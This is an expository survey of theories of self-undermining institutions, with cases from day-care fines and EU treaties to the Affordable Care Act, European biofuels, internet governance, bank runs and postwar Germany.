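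In Besley and Persson's model, people with democratic values are happier under democracy, so their share of the population grows under democracy and shrinks under autocracy. A country therefore tends to become steadily more democratic if that share is above a certain level, and less democratic if it is below. Besley and Persson find that, of 50 countries with records going back to 1875, three were never democratic and the largest group moved both toward and away from democracy. The share of people who rated the importance of democracy at 9 or 10 out of 10 was about 25% higher in countries that had become democratic once and stayed that way. This fits the model, but countries whose people already valued democracy may simply have been better at keeping it.

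Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2024), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, address this problem by comparing people of different ages within a country, and people of the same age across countries and over time. They used surveys from 110 countries and counted how many years each person had lived under democracy since the age of six. Ten more years under democracy raised support for it by about 4% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If the effect accumulates at this rate, fifty years would make about as much difference to support as finishing high school.

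Almost all of this increase in support for democracy came from years when democracy was working well. Acemoglu and colleagues measured success by economic growth, control of corruption, peace and public spending, and found that ten years of successful democracy raised support by 4% to 8% of a standard deviation. Years under an unsuccessful democracy had no significant effect. The standard for growth was quite low, excluding only about the worst quarter of years. Successful autocracies did not gain support in the same way.

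A general shift in attitudes could have produced both democracy and support for it, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for signs of one. Democracy before a person was born did not affect their support for it, and years under democracy did not change people's opinions about family or neighbours. The results were similar when immigrants were compared by the country they had left. In separate surveys, the effect of living under democracy on support for it was clear in Asia but less consistent in Latin America, where some estimates were close to zero.

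These findings are good evidence that democracy can be self-reinforcing, but they don't fully fit Besley and Persson's model. In that model, living under democracy is enough to spread democratic values, while in the surveys democracy also has to perform well. Acemoglu and colleagues interpret the effect as learning. It appears throughout people's lives, whereas a value absorbed in childhood should depend mostly on early experience. Democracy may therefore change people's beliefs about what it can do for them rather than their values, and Greif and Laitin's theory already covers changes in beliefs.

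### When a fine replaces a sense of duty

Institutions can also weaken the values they depend on. In *The Moral Economy* (2016), the economist Samuel Bowles argues that fines and bonuses designed for selfish people can make people more selfish. An incentive may lead people to see a duty as a purchase. Over time, it may also change which values people learn.

The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents came late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six of the centres introduced a fine for twelve weeks, while the other four served as a comparison. The fine was 10 shekels (under $3) for being more than ten minutes late, and parents were already paying 1,400 shekels a month. Late arrivals went up and stayed up after the fine ended.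 Zviran's *Monetary Fine Encourage Parents to Pick Their Child Late from Daycare*, a consultancy's summary of the experiment, reports that they roughly doubled, from about eight a week at each centre.

A parent who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now think of the extra time as something they had paid for. If the guilt had been as bad as losing 20 shekels, and the 10-shekel fine removed it, the cost of being late fell from 20 shekels to 10. By this explanation, ending the fine should have reduced the cost to zero and made parents later still, but lateness stayed at about its new level. Perhaps some of the guilt came back, or perhaps few parents had a use for more time, even if it was free.

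Parents may also have learned from the 10-shekel fine that the centre didn't consider lateness very serious, and they would still know this after the fine ended. Before the fine, a cautious parent might have worried about annoying the staff or even losing the child's place, because the contract gave a closing time but did not mention a penalty. On this explanation, parents' values never changed. The experiment also ended only about a month after the fine did, which is too soon to show that the old norm had gone permanently.

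The result does not apply to every fine. When a French city fined parents for late pick-ups at its municipal centres, lateness fell over the first year. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the centres could exclude a child as a last resort. The scheme differed from Haifa's in so many ways that it is hard to say which differences mattered, but parents had less reason to treat this fine as a cheap babysitting fee.

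The Haifa fine was also not self-undermining in the strict sense. Researchers introduced it from outside, and it weakened an older institution, the custom of arriving on time. It would be self-undermining if it needed parents' goodwill to work, for example because teachers relied on them to report their own lateness. Fines and weak norms can even reinforce each other, which makes them complements in Bisin and Verdier's sense, if fines weaken a sense of duty and managers respond with more fines. Communities could then settle into either strong norms with few fines or weak norms with many.

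### Are values too slow to explain anything?

Values may change too slowly to explain why an institution changed when it did, which is what historians usually want to know. Germany's Weimar Republic, for example, lasted about fourteen years. Estimates from Acemoglu and colleagues imply that even if all of those years had been successful, they would have raised support for democracy by only about 6% to 11% of a standard deviation. That seems far too little to decide whether the republic survived.

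Besley and Persson can reply that values matter because they change slowly. Many countries have switched between democracy and autocracy several times, so the form of government can hardly explain how a country's past affects its future. Values are a better explanation because they last through the switches. In their model, a slow decline in democratic values can also leave a country vulnerable to a ruler with an unusually strong reason to cancel an election.

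This reply works for which countries are vulnerable, but values explain much less about when the change happens, because that still depends mostly on the ruler. *From liberal economic policies to liberal political institutions* (Besley and Persson, 2025) describes the recent growth of liberal political institutions as gradual and sometimes stuttering. Slowly changing values and irregular shocks would produce roughly that pattern, but many other theories would also fit it.

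Measuring values is a more serious difficulty. The survey questions that Acemoglu and colleagues use date from 1994 or later. Historians of medieval Genoa or Victorian Britain usually have to infer values from what people did, so using those values to explain the same behaviour would be circular. Experiments like those on the legacy of the Kuba Kingdom avoid this by measuring honesty separately, but they do so centuries after the institution began.

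It's also unclear how well survey answers predict behaviour. Earlier research found no clear link between people's reported support for democracy and their political behaviour. Acemoglu and colleagues do find that democracies with more public support had fewer coups and stronger growth after economic shocks, but they call this evidence only suggestive. The cultural multiplier measures how much changing values add to a reform's effect or reduce it, but nobody had estimated it when Bisin and Verdier published their model in 2024.

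## The view that conflict and side effects turn people against an institution

Late pickups at the Haifa day-care centres suited parents but made teachers stay later. On a fourth view, most institutions contain conflicts like this, and these conflicts are the main reason institutions change from within. People accept a rule because it is the best deal they can get at the time. They then look for loopholes, and the rule's side effects may turn some of its supporters into opponents.

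### Rules that favour whoever can wait

The political scientist Jack Knight developed the first part of this view in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1992). As Aydinonat and Ylikoski explain, Knight treats institutions as by-products of conflicts over who gets what. The people who make a rule want an advantage over others, and any benefit to the whole group is incidental. The side that would lose less if negotiations failed usually gets the rule it prefers, because the other side has to settle.

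Suppose a mill owner and the local farmers need a rule for dividing a yearly gain of 10. Each side can insist on 7 or accept 3. If both insist, the mill stands idle for a year, and the owner gets 2 from rents while the farmers get nothing. If p is the chance that the other side will insist, then insisting is worth 7(1 − p) + 2p to the owner but only 7(1 − p) to the farmers. The owner should therefore insist if p is below 80%, while the farmers should insist only if p is below about 57%. Both sides can work this out, so the farmers expect the owner to insist, and they settle for 3.

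This explains why a rule favours one side, which the example of driving on the right can't do, because drivers don't care which side of the road they all use. It explains less about change. Aydinonat and Ylikoski point out that Knight emphasises how hard it is to shift a rule once everyone expects others to follow it, and that he takes compliance for granted. But change could begin at the mill if the farmers save until they too could live on 2 through an idle year. They can then hold out as long as the owner. The weakness that produced the old division is gone, and the division survives only because people expect it to.

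### Treaties with gaps

In 2003 Henry Farrell and Adrienne Héritier added a more direct source of change to Knight's approach. They treated formal rules as incomplete contracts, agreements that don't cover every situation. Negotiators can't foresee every case, and they sometimes leave a point vague because they would never agree on a clear version.

Their example is the European Union. The member states' governments write its treaties, but the Commission, the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers use those treaties every day to make laws. The Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and Council amend and pass them. Each body wants more say over legislation, so they bargain over what the unclear passages in the treaties mean. The result depends on their formal powers, their resources, how long each can wait, and how much failing to agree would hurt it. These bargains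 become informal rules, which the governments have to deal with when they next negotiate a treaty. They can write an informal rule into the new treaty or try to abolish it, but if they can't agree on either, the rule stays.

The Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, shows how conflict can turn people against an institution. If talks between the Parliament and the Council broke down, the Council could go back to its own text, which became law unless an absolute majority of the Parliament rejected it. This rule formally favored the Council. But the Parliament adopted an internal procedure for opposing any such text, and in 1994 it rejected one on telephone services. Losing a law mattered less to the Parliament than to the government holding the Council's presidency, which wanted results within its six-month term. In the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, the governments removed the Council's option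 to go back to its own text.

Here the daily use of a rule helped bring about its formal replacement. Whether this counts as self-undermining depends on which institution is meant, as it did with the French state's control of the economy. One division of power within the EU eroded, but the EU as a whole did not become weaker.

### How a policy can create its own opponents

A law can also change who wants to keep it. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for a policy's effects on its own later politics. Most early research studied policies that build support, such as pensions, which create pensioners who want to keep them. In 2015 Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways a policy can instead build pressure for major change. They were writing about democracies, where a policy's survival depends largely on political support, so self-undermining here means eroding that support.

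The first is that organised groups suffer losses they didn't expect. A group may accept a law for its early benefits and discover its drawbacks later, or a last-minute compromise may harm people nobody had considered. This is most likely when the law is complicated, has never been tried elsewhere, or interacts with other laws. In several American states, for example, electric utilities and fossil fuel companies fought clean energy laws much harder once they realised how much the laws would cost them. Losers are also more likely to fight if the losses come before they have had time to adapt, and if they are already organised or can turn to a court or a friendlier government.

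The second involves politicians and voters. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so a policy's opponents may win more votes by talking about its victims than its supporters can by talking about its beneficiaries. Suppose a law makes 60% of voters better off by 1 and 40% worse off by 1, and losses feel twice as bad as gains feel good. Per 100 voters, the gains count for 60 and the losses for 80, so the law is a political liability even though most people benefit. This should matter most when the parties are far apart, the losses are easy to see and voters know little about the details. But public attention fades, and politicians who repeatedly fail to repeal a policy may give up.

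The same arithmetic protects the law once people regard their new benefits as theirs, because repeal would then impose losses that count for 120 and bring gains that count for only 40. A policy is therefore most vulnerable to this kind of attack when it is new, before its beneficiaries have anything to lose.

The third is a growing menu of alternatives. While a policy seems to be working, officials consider only small repairs. If the repairs keep failing, the people the policy harms have a reason to pay for research into something different. They are more likely to find an alternative where expertise is spread among universities, parties and interest groups than where a few officials control it. Even a widely disliked policy, like the village's Saturday market, may survive if there is no workable alternative.

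### The Affordable Care Act

The best-studied case is the Affordable Care Act, the US health care law of 2010. It subsidised private insurance, extended the public Medicaid programme to more poor people, stopped insurers from turning away the sick and charged most people who went uninsured. No Republican in Congress voted for the final bill. Supporters expected the law to become popular once millions of people had benefited, but five years later its position still looked weak. Oberlander and Weaver (2015) suggested in *Unraveling from Within?* that this was partly because feedback from the law itself was undermining public support.

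There was some evidence for this. In late 2013 insurers cancelled millions of policies that didn't meet the new standards, although President Barack Obama had promised that people who liked their plans could keep them. Republican politicians made full use of this visible loss. But Oberlander also found, in *Implementing the Affordable Care Act*, that the law overcame many obstacles and greatly expanded access to insurance.

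It is harder to determine whether people's experience of the law changed their politics. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler followed the same Americans over time and found that the law's benefits and burdens pulled opinion in some directions, while party loyalty and distrust of government pulled it in others. In 2021 Hobbs and Hopkins found that different parts of the law had moved different groups in opposite directions, and that these effects roughly cancelled out. Overall opinion can therefore look stable in polls even when a law has had considerable effects on people's views.

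In 2017, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, they tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act. They narrowly failed, in large part because they couldn't agree on an alternative that wouldn't leave 20 million or more people without cover. Polls on the law turned favourable that year, once people had a realistic prospect of losing it. As in the example above, loss aversion now worked in the law's favour instead of against it.

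Since then the law has lost some parts and gained others. Congress cut the charge on uninsured people to zero from 2019. In 2021 the Supreme Court dismissed another challenge to the law, and Congress made the insurance subsidies more generous. By 2025 about 24 million people had signed up for plans through the law's marketplaces. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut future Medicaid spending, and the extra subsidies lapsed at the end of the year. These losses are serious for the people affected, but they leave most of the 2010 structure in place.

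The early prediction was therefore right about the charge on the uninsured but mostly wrong about the law as a whole. The charge was an obvious cost to people who often got nothing they wanted in return, and Congress removed it. The later cuts resulted more from which party held power, and from the expiry date on the extra subsidies, than from growing resentment of the law. Patashnik and Zelizer had argued in 2013 that how far a reform can remake politics depends on its opponents' strategies as well as its own design. Galvin and Thurston, in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, likewise warned that some policies never take hold and that building its own support is only one of the things a policy might do. The Affordable Care Act did build enough support to survive, but this became clear only after about seven years and a serious threat of repeal.

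### European biofuels

The European Union's support for biofuels is a clearer case of a policy that lost some of its own supporters. The policy was meant to help the climate, farmers and energy security, which brought together farmers, fuel producers and environmental groups. Skogstad (2017), in *Policy Feedback and Self-Reinforcing and Self-Undermining Processes in EU Biofuels Policy*, traces the policy from the late 1990s to 2015. At first, the policy mostly strengthened its own support. After 2009, the balance shifted towards undermining that support, as researchers learned more about the environmental damage caused by fuels made from food crops.

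Much of that damage was indirect. If European drivers burn rapeseed oil, somebody else may clear a forest to grow the cooking oil that Europe no longer supplies. The 2009 law left such effects out of its rules but required the Commission to report on them by 2010. According to *Seven years’ biofuels deliberations teaches us ‘put quality before quantity’*, by Transport & Environment, a campaign group that opposed the policy, the results showed that many biofuels were bad for the climate. Biodiesel, which made up 70% of the EU's biofuel use, did especially badly. In October 2012 the Commission proposed that fuels from food crops should supply no more than 5% of transport energy by 2020. The Parliament and the Council took another two and a half years to agree on a limit of 7%.

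This reversal depended more on information than on pressure from the policy's obvious losers. Kupzok (2015), in *The Fragility of Norms*, notes that the 2012 proposal went against powerful economic, bureaucratic and national interests, which had successfully promoted biofuels for two decades. Because supporters had justified the policy partly by its benefits for the climate, evidence that it harmed the climate gave some of them a reason to withdraw their support. A policy that had only promised to help farmers would have been less vulnerable to this evidence.

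Biofuels also show why undermining a policy seldom leads to its abolition. The EU capped the fuels that did the damage, but the industry continued. The policy had created factories, jobs and farm contracts, and EU laws need broad agreement among governments with different interests. Skogstad finds that this need for consensus and the scheduled reviews each contributed to sustaining the policy and to weakening it. Jacobs and Weaver likewise expect that a policy's harmful effects will generally put reform on the agenda, while the support it has built will limit what the reform can do.

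### Backlash

Some policies provoke resistance almost at once. In the 1970s the US government required new cars to have a device that kept the car from starting until the driver buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974. The political scientist Eric Patashnik lists this episode among many backlashes, which he defines as widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted policy change.

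Patashnik found 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash". The most appeared in 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017, 2016 and 2019. In the 1960s most of the articles were about civil rights, but by the 2010s the word appeared in stories about many other subjects, including health care, trade and immigration. He attributes the spread to polarised parties, rapid cultural change and the growth of government into more areas where people can object. The count partly reflects one newspaper's vocabulary, so it is better evidence that backlash has spread to new subjects than that people have become angrier.

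Government growth is the most interesting of these causes for this topic, because it would make backlash a side effect of policy in general. But a backlash does not necessarily mean that a policy is undermining itself. Patashnik stresses that backlash is not automatic and usually combines real public anger with encouragement from politicians. Many opponents of civil rights laws, for example, had opposed them before they passed. The seat-belt device is different, because a driver with no opinion on car regulation could come to hate it after a week of trouble starting the car with a bag of shopping on the front seat.

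### How the open internet was turned against its makers

The largest case in this literature concerns the rules of the internet. Farrell and Newman argue in *The Janus Face of the Liberal International Information Order* that the rules democracies had promoted to spread their own values ended up making those democracies doubt the rules.

In the 1990s the United States wanted information to flow freely across borders, with private bodies rather than governments in charge. It kept the internet away from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in which every government has a say. ICANN, a Californian non-profit organisation, took over the management of internet addresses. At home, Section 230 of a 1996 law protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted and let them remove posts without becoming liable. President Bill Clinton suggested that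 censoring the internet was nearly impossible. American officials expected the arrangement to reinforce itself, because open communication would weaken dictatorships and each new democracy would then support open communication.

Authoritarian governments believed much the same thing and were alarmed by it. They thought social media had helped bring down governments in the former Soviet Union and later in the Arab world. China and Russia tried to move control to the ITU, where they would have more power. At a UN summit process between 2002 and 2005, many democracies were also unhappy with American control, but the critics couldn't agree on what should replace it. The European Union wanted a larger role for governments but distrusted the authoritarian ones, while Japan was willing to accept the American position. The United States gave other governments a little more influence within ICANN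 and blocked other changes. When Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the United States had been using its position for mass surveillance, modest concessions were again enough to contain the opposition.

Since they couldn't change the rules, these governments tried to adapt to them. China's market was large enough that it could push out foreign companies and grow its own, which it could censor. Russia had let foreign platforms in and lacked the technology to block them cleanly, so it learned to use them. In 2012, paid commenters posed as members of the Russian opposition and posted extreme material to discourage moderates from joining protests. A hacker broke into opposition leader Alexei Navalny's email. Such methods were meant to confuse and divide opponents, which took less effort than silencing them.

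Russia then used the same methods abroad. Many of the automated accounts that spread its propaganda during the 2014 conflict in Ukraine were several years old, and their makers had probably created them to use against Russians. In 2016 Russian operatives stole and leaked emails from Hillary Clinton's side of the US presidential campaign, while others posed as Americans on the left and the right.

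Farrell and Newman call this conversion, the redirection of an institution to a purpose its makers didn't intend. They combine it with drift, in which an institution's rules stay the same while changing circumstances alter their effects. The platforms had become the main regulators of online speech, but they made their money from advertising, which depended on holding people's attention. An internal Facebook study of extremism in Germany in 2016 found that the company's own recommendations accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. Section 230 dated from the days of small discussion boards. Congress had narrowed it in 2018 for content that facilitates sex trafficking, but otherwise it still protected companies that now chose what billions of people saw.

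By 2020 democratic governments were turning against both openness and self-regulation. Both main candidates for US president wanted to abolish Section 230. The European Court of Justice had made it easier for governments to order platforms to remove posts, and India was preparing to limit the platforms' legal protection. China, meanwhile, had returned to the ITU to propose new technical standards that would make central control easier.

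Farrell and Newman compare their explanation with two others. If openness reinforced itself, democracies should have become more attached to it. If authoritarian states had only protected themselves, the result should have been a stalemate, with the internet open in some countries and closed in others. Neither explanation predicts that the open countries would lose confidence in openness. The comparison is useful, although Farrell and Newman developed their account after the change had happened. They also don't specify when such a process should generally occur, except to suggest that it is more likely when opponents can't change the rules directly.

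Farrell and Newman report that most political scientists think Russian propaganda is very unlikely to have changed enough votes to decide an election. But the case requires only that politicians in democracies believed in the threat, or at least acted as though they did. This weakens the case in one respect, because support for the institution could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the internet's actual effects. Donald Trump objected to Section 230 because platforms removed too much, and Joe Biden because they left too much up. Opponents who want opposite things can find it hard to replace a rule, and Congress had not repealed Section 230 by the end of 2025. The EU went further in 2022 with the Digital Services Act, which put large platforms under public supervision.

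### When people stop complying

Loss of support matters more directly when an institution depends on people's willingness to obey. Ferrara (2022), in *The Development of Political Institutions*, describes decay as a spiral in which some people stop complying, the institution works less well, and others then have a reason to stop too. The spiral can begin when those who lose from the rules gain the power to ignore them. It can also begin with a loss of legitimacy, when people stop believing the rules are right or deliver what they should.

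Suppose a scandal leads 4% of taxpayers to stop paying, and each percentage point lost worsens public services enough to drive away another half a point the next year. Further losses of 2%, 1% and so on eventually bring the total to 8%. If each point instead drives away another 1.2 points, the yearly losses grow from 4% to 4.8% and 5.8%, and more than a fifth of taxpayers have stopped after four years. The same scandal can therefore cause a limited loss or start a collapse. This fits Ferrara's insistence that decay is neither inevitable nor irreversible, since a government that restores services or catches more evaders can push the number of points each lost point drives away back below one.

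An institution's success can erode its legitimacy. A ruling group that has become secure may lose interest in serving anyone else. Critics can also hold the group to its official justification, as Martin Luther King Jr. did when he described the promise of equality in America's founding documents as an unpaid promissory note. Such criticism is hard to dismiss because it appeals to principles that the powerful claim to share.

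People don't give up their loyalties easily, though. Drawing on psychology, Ferrara argues that they tend to explain away an institution's failures, partly because admitting them would make their past support look foolish. They are more likely to change their minds when friends or respected leaders do, and when the evidence is new and hard to argue with. Weak criticism can even strengthen their original view. Once they have switched, they may remember having had doubts all along. This would produce a long period of apparent loyalty followed by a rapid loss of it. Greif and Laitin describe a similar pattern, but their valley families kept the peace because it still benefited them, while Ferrara's loyal subjects may go on obeying an institution that has stopped serving them because they prefer not to notice the change.

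Rulers can respond with force, but this takes money from the services that earned people's consent, and the extra policing may cause more resentment. The damage can also spread to other institutions that resemble the failing one.

Ferrara's book is mostly theory, and its psychological evidence comes from individuals rather than collapsing states. Testing it would require measuring legitimacy separately from obedience. Otherwise the explanation would be circular, as it is when values are inferred from behaviour. The spiral also often begins with an outside event, such as a recession or a new ideology. In those cases the institution's own workings explain how far the decay goes but not why it started.

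### Telling self-undermining from ordinary opposition

Every institution has critics, so opposition is evidence that an institution is undermining itself only if the institution's own effects produced it. Republicans in Congress opposed the Affordable Care Act before it had any effects, whereas people whose insurers cancelled their policies in 2013 had a new grievance. In Farrell and Newman's case, the open internet, governments that had built and defended the system changed their minds. That is better evidence than the hostility of Russia and China, which disliked the open internet early on.

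It also matters whether the institution needs the people it is losing. Environmental groups had helped to justify biofuels to the public, and without them the policy was harder to defend. Complaints from people an institution does not need may go on for decades, even alongside a stable policy that solves only part of a problem. In the United States, Medicare and Medicaid covered many of the old and the poor, the people private insurers served worst. Others still complained about the gaps, but covering the most urgent cases reduced the pressure for a universal scheme.

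Finally, the opposition has to change the policy. There is less research on this step than the number of policy feedback studies suggests. One recent review of those studies found that more than half of the articles did not address feedback loops. A typical study might show that a programme changed people's opinions or made them more likely to vote, without examining whether lawmakers then altered the programme. The better experiments have made the evidence for effects on opinion and voting much more convincing, but they usually cover a short period, and changes to the programme can take many years.

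Even researchers who emphasise self-undermining feedback generally accept that policies usually reinforce themselves. Their cases, like Greif and Laitin's, can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because researchers are far more likely to study a policy that collapses than one that people complain about for decades but keep.

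## Does the cause of change lie inside the institution?

In 1909 the House of Lords rejected the British government's budget. Two years later the government took away the Lords' power to veto most laws. This change came from outside the House of Lords, because a government based in the House of Commons imposed it, but from inside Parliament, because the Lords' use of their veto had turned the Commons against them.

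James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen use the House of Lords as an example of step-by-step reform in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2009). The Lords lost powers in 1911, life peerages followed in 1958, and most hereditary members were removed around the end of the century. Each step could also be called internal or external, depending on where one draws the institution's boundary.

### Where an institution ends

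Greif and Laitin accept that one institution can contain another. They treat both a country's political regime and the pattern of ethnic voting within it as institutions. They add that the distinction between a parameter and a quasi-parameter is not rigid and depends on evidence of what the institution alters. On this view, a cause is internal if the institution produced it. The wealth of Genoa's merchants was not part of the city's rules, but it counts as internal to the extent that it resulted from the peace between the clans.

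The period a study covers can also affect whether a cause counts as internal. Ferdinand Marcos, who ruled the Philippines from 1965 to 1986, left behind weak parties and patronage politics that have troubled the country's democracy ever since. This legacy is external in a study of the democracy that began in 1986, but internal in a study of Philippine government since independence in 1946, where it is one period's effect on the next.

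Almost every cause of change is internal if the institution is defined to include the whole society, and almost none is if it is defined as only the written rules. So the claim that an institution destroyed itself means little unless the researcher has defined the institution, preferably before looking at how it ended.

Even with the boundary settled, a collapse may have no single source. Suppose a trading system holds as long as δ, the weight traders put on the future, is at least 0.5. Over a century, δ falls from 0.8 to 0.45 in towns that use the system, and from 0.8 to 0.6 in similar towns that don't. The general trend accounts for 0.20 of the fall and the system's own effects for the other 0.15. Either one alone would have left δ above 0.5. Because the collapse required both, a researcher can't sensibly assign a share of it to each, as they can with the fall in δ.

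### Source and speed

Political scientists have often linked sudden change to outside causes and gradual change to inside causes. Research on critical junctures studies short periods in which a few choices set a country's course for a long time. Collier and Munck report the criticism that this research relies too heavily on outside shocks and neglects gradual change. Critics of the research have mostly studied slow change from within.

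Gerschewski argues in *Explanations of Institutional Change* (2021) that whether a cause comes from inside or outside the institution is separate from whether it acts suddenly or gradually, which gives four combinations.

| | Sudden cause | Gradual cause |
|---|---|---|
| **From outside** | Napoleon's army ends the Venetian republic in 1797 | Email and online messages replace letters in Denmark |
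| **From inside** | Depositors run on a bank that promised them cash on demand | Genoa's clans grow rich under the peace and arm against each other |

Gerschewski calls the two neglected combinations, gradual pressure from outside and sudden rupture from within, the "missing diagonal". The columns describe the cause, so the farming valley belongs in the right-hand one. Its peace ended in a single year, but the cause developed gradually as its barns filled over eight years.

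Gradual outside pressure is easy to mistake for self-undermining, because both produce a long decline with no dramatic event. Denmark's postal company delivered its last letters at the end of 2025, after letter volumes had fallen by about 90% since 2000. The letter post did not cause the switch to email. But outside pressure can set off an internal spiral. Once volumes fall, each letter costs more to deliver, and higher prices drive away more senders.

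Sudden breaks caused entirely from within an institution are harder to find. A bank run seems to be the clearest example. Banks lend out deposits for years but promise depositors that they can withdraw their money at any time. This promise attracts depositors, but it also gives each of them a reason to withdraw first if they expect the others to withdraw. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day.

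Yet runs seem to bring down banks that were already in trouble. *Bank Failures* (2026) finds that, in American banking history, banks that failed after a run had similarly weak finances to banks that failed without one. Runs did not bring down observably stronger banks. On average, creditors of failed banks recovered 75% of what they were owed. A shortfall that large suggests that many of the banks were insolvent anyway, although selling assets in a hurry also lowers their price. The evidence can't show how many weak but solvent banks would have survived without a run.

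Rising interest rates had been reducing the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds for a year before its customers panicked. The bank weakened gradually from a largely external cause, but the final rupture had a sudden, internal one. Gerschewski intends the typology to capture sequences like this, which a single label for the whole collapse would hide.

*Endogenous Dynamics of Institutional Change* describes how a rupture can also start small, with individual departures from a rule that build into a cascade. Whether they do depends on what people gain by departing, how much more they gain when their neighbours do the same, and whether the state goes along with it. Suppose the law closes all 100 shops in a town on Sundays. One shopkeeper will open regardless, a second will open once one other has, a third once two others have, and so on, until all 100 shops are open. If the second shopkeeper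 waited for two others instead, only one shop would open. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain riots. A historian comparing two such towns would find no big event to explain why only one of them changed.

Gerschewski also argues that writers on institutions should distinguish "erosion" from "decay", which most of them use interchangeably. In geology, wind and water erode a stone from outside, while a radioactive element decays because of its own structure. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* similarly argues for reserving "path dependence" for processes that are both endogenous and self-reinforcing. Applying the term to every kind of historical influence leaves researchers with fewer explanations to choose from.

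### Would the same shock have done it earlier?

Suppose an outside shock brings down an institution after a long internal decline. The decline contributed to the fall if the institution would have survived the same shock at an earlier date. Otherwise, the decline made no difference to whether the institution fell. If the institution would soon have failed without the shock, the shock affected only the timing.

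In the valley, the rumour of war would have ended the peace after four years but not after two, so the filling of the barns was part of the cause. A shock that cut δ by 0.40 would have ended the peace at any time, however full the barns were.

In Genoa the shock was that the emperor became distracted in 1164. Before 1154 the city had faced little outside threat and had been at peace, so the absence of a threat was evidently not enough to start a civil war then.

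*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* explains the reasoning behind this kind of test. To find out whether some aspect of an event was necessary for an outcome, one imagines removing it and asks whether the outcome would still have occurred. If the emperor had remained a threat, the civil war would probably not have begun in 1164. It would probably not have begun then either if the emperor had turned away but Genoa had still been as poor and lightly armed as before 1154. The emperor's turning away and Genoa's growth in wealth and arms therefore both seem to have been necessary.

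But the test doesn't establish that the clans' own arrangement produced the wealth. The clans expanded their trade while the emperor was threatening them, so outside pressure produced some of the wealth that later made peace harder to keep. Losing a threat also differs from never having had one, because clans that expected the emperor to restrain everyone may have made investments in those ten years that they would not have made otherwise.

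Surprise also does not show that a change came from outside the institution. Greif and Laitin call the German civil wars unexpected, and *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* defines a contingent event as one that people do not expect. But a run can surprise a bank's managers just as much, even though their own promises made it possible.

A proper test needs at least two shocks of similar size at different dates. The researcher must measure their size separately from the damage they did, or any shock that topples an institution will look large. The researcher also needs dated records of whatever is supposed to have weakened the institution. For Genoa, these could be customs receipts and the building dates of the clans' towers, from before and after 1154. Ideally, the same shock would also have hit a similar institution that had not weakened.

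A researcher who studies only collapsed institutions can easily see erosion where there was none. Suppose institutions never weaken, and each shock has a 20% chance of toppling any institution still standing. After five shocks, 67% will have fallen. Of these, 70% will have survived at least one earlier shock of the same size, which is the pattern a researcher would expect from erosion. The researcher has to include the survivors and check whether older institutions are more likely to fall to a given shock than younger ones. This is feasible for written constitutions, whose start and end dates are usually known.

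Including the survivors can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose half of all institutions have a 40% chance of collapsing in each shock and the other half have a 10% chance. The first shock destroys 25% of them. Because it destroys more of the fragile ones, the second destroys only 22% of the survivors. Institutions seem to grow stronger with age even though none of them has changed.

### Do rules have any force of their own?

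Mahoney and Thelen, among others, see institutions as arenas of conflict. In their view, gradual change from within is normal because rules never cover every case, people bend and reinterpret them, and the coalitions behind them shift. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, accepts much of this but objects that it leaves institutions with too little causal force. If a rule is whatever the strongest coalition currently makes of it, the rule is just a by-product of the coalition, which explains what happens.

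Capoccia suggests two ways rules can withstand pressure from below. First, people who control when a reform comes up for discussion can delay it until the public has lost interest and the coalition for change has broken up. Second, many connected laws can use the same categories. American welfare policy, for example, has long divided the poor into the deserving and the undeserving, and Brian Steensland found that this division helped defeat plans for a guaranteed income in the 1960s and 1970s. Judges and officials also tend to respect established categories because they care about their reputations.

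Researchers can measure how entrenched a category is without looking at whether the institution lasted. Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh, for instance, checked for ethnic categories in nine areas of policy, including censuses, marriage and education, and gave each country a score from 0 to 9. This avoids the circular argument of explaining an institution's survival by its strength when the only evidence of its strength is that it survived.

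Capoccia's main example is West Germany, whose 1949 constitution allowed the state to act against people and groups that threatened the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". The Constitutional Court defined this phrase in 1952. The laws on parties, associations, free speech and public employment all used the same distinction between legitimate and illegitimate politics. The political vetting of civil servants caused a bitter dispute in the 1970s, but the rules continued to work in much the same way.

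The theorists of gradual change can reply that they do give institutions a role, since in their work the form of change depends on how much discretion the rules leave and how many people can block a reform. Capoccia answers that this explains which kind of change to expect but not real stability. Capoccia concedes that entrenched categories can fall, as those behind all-male suffrage did, but argues that this takes a great deal of time and effort. The German case remains open to doubt, because the laws may have been consistent only because most West Germans already agreed with them, and prosperity and Allied troops may have kept the system stable anyway.

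This criticism applies less to Greif and Laitin. In their theory, the institution itself both keeps behaviour regular and alters people's wealth or numbers. The theory does not explain which institution will come next, or whether anything durable will.

### Germany between 1918 and 1949

Bernhard (2015), in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence*, examines the thirty years before West Germany became stable. In theories of critical junctures, a turning point generally leads to a lasting arrangement. But in Germany the empire gave way to a republic in 1918, the republic to Nazi dictatorship in 1933, and the dictatorship to foreign occupation in 1945. A lasting democracy began only in 1949, with the founding of the Federal Republic in the western part of the country.

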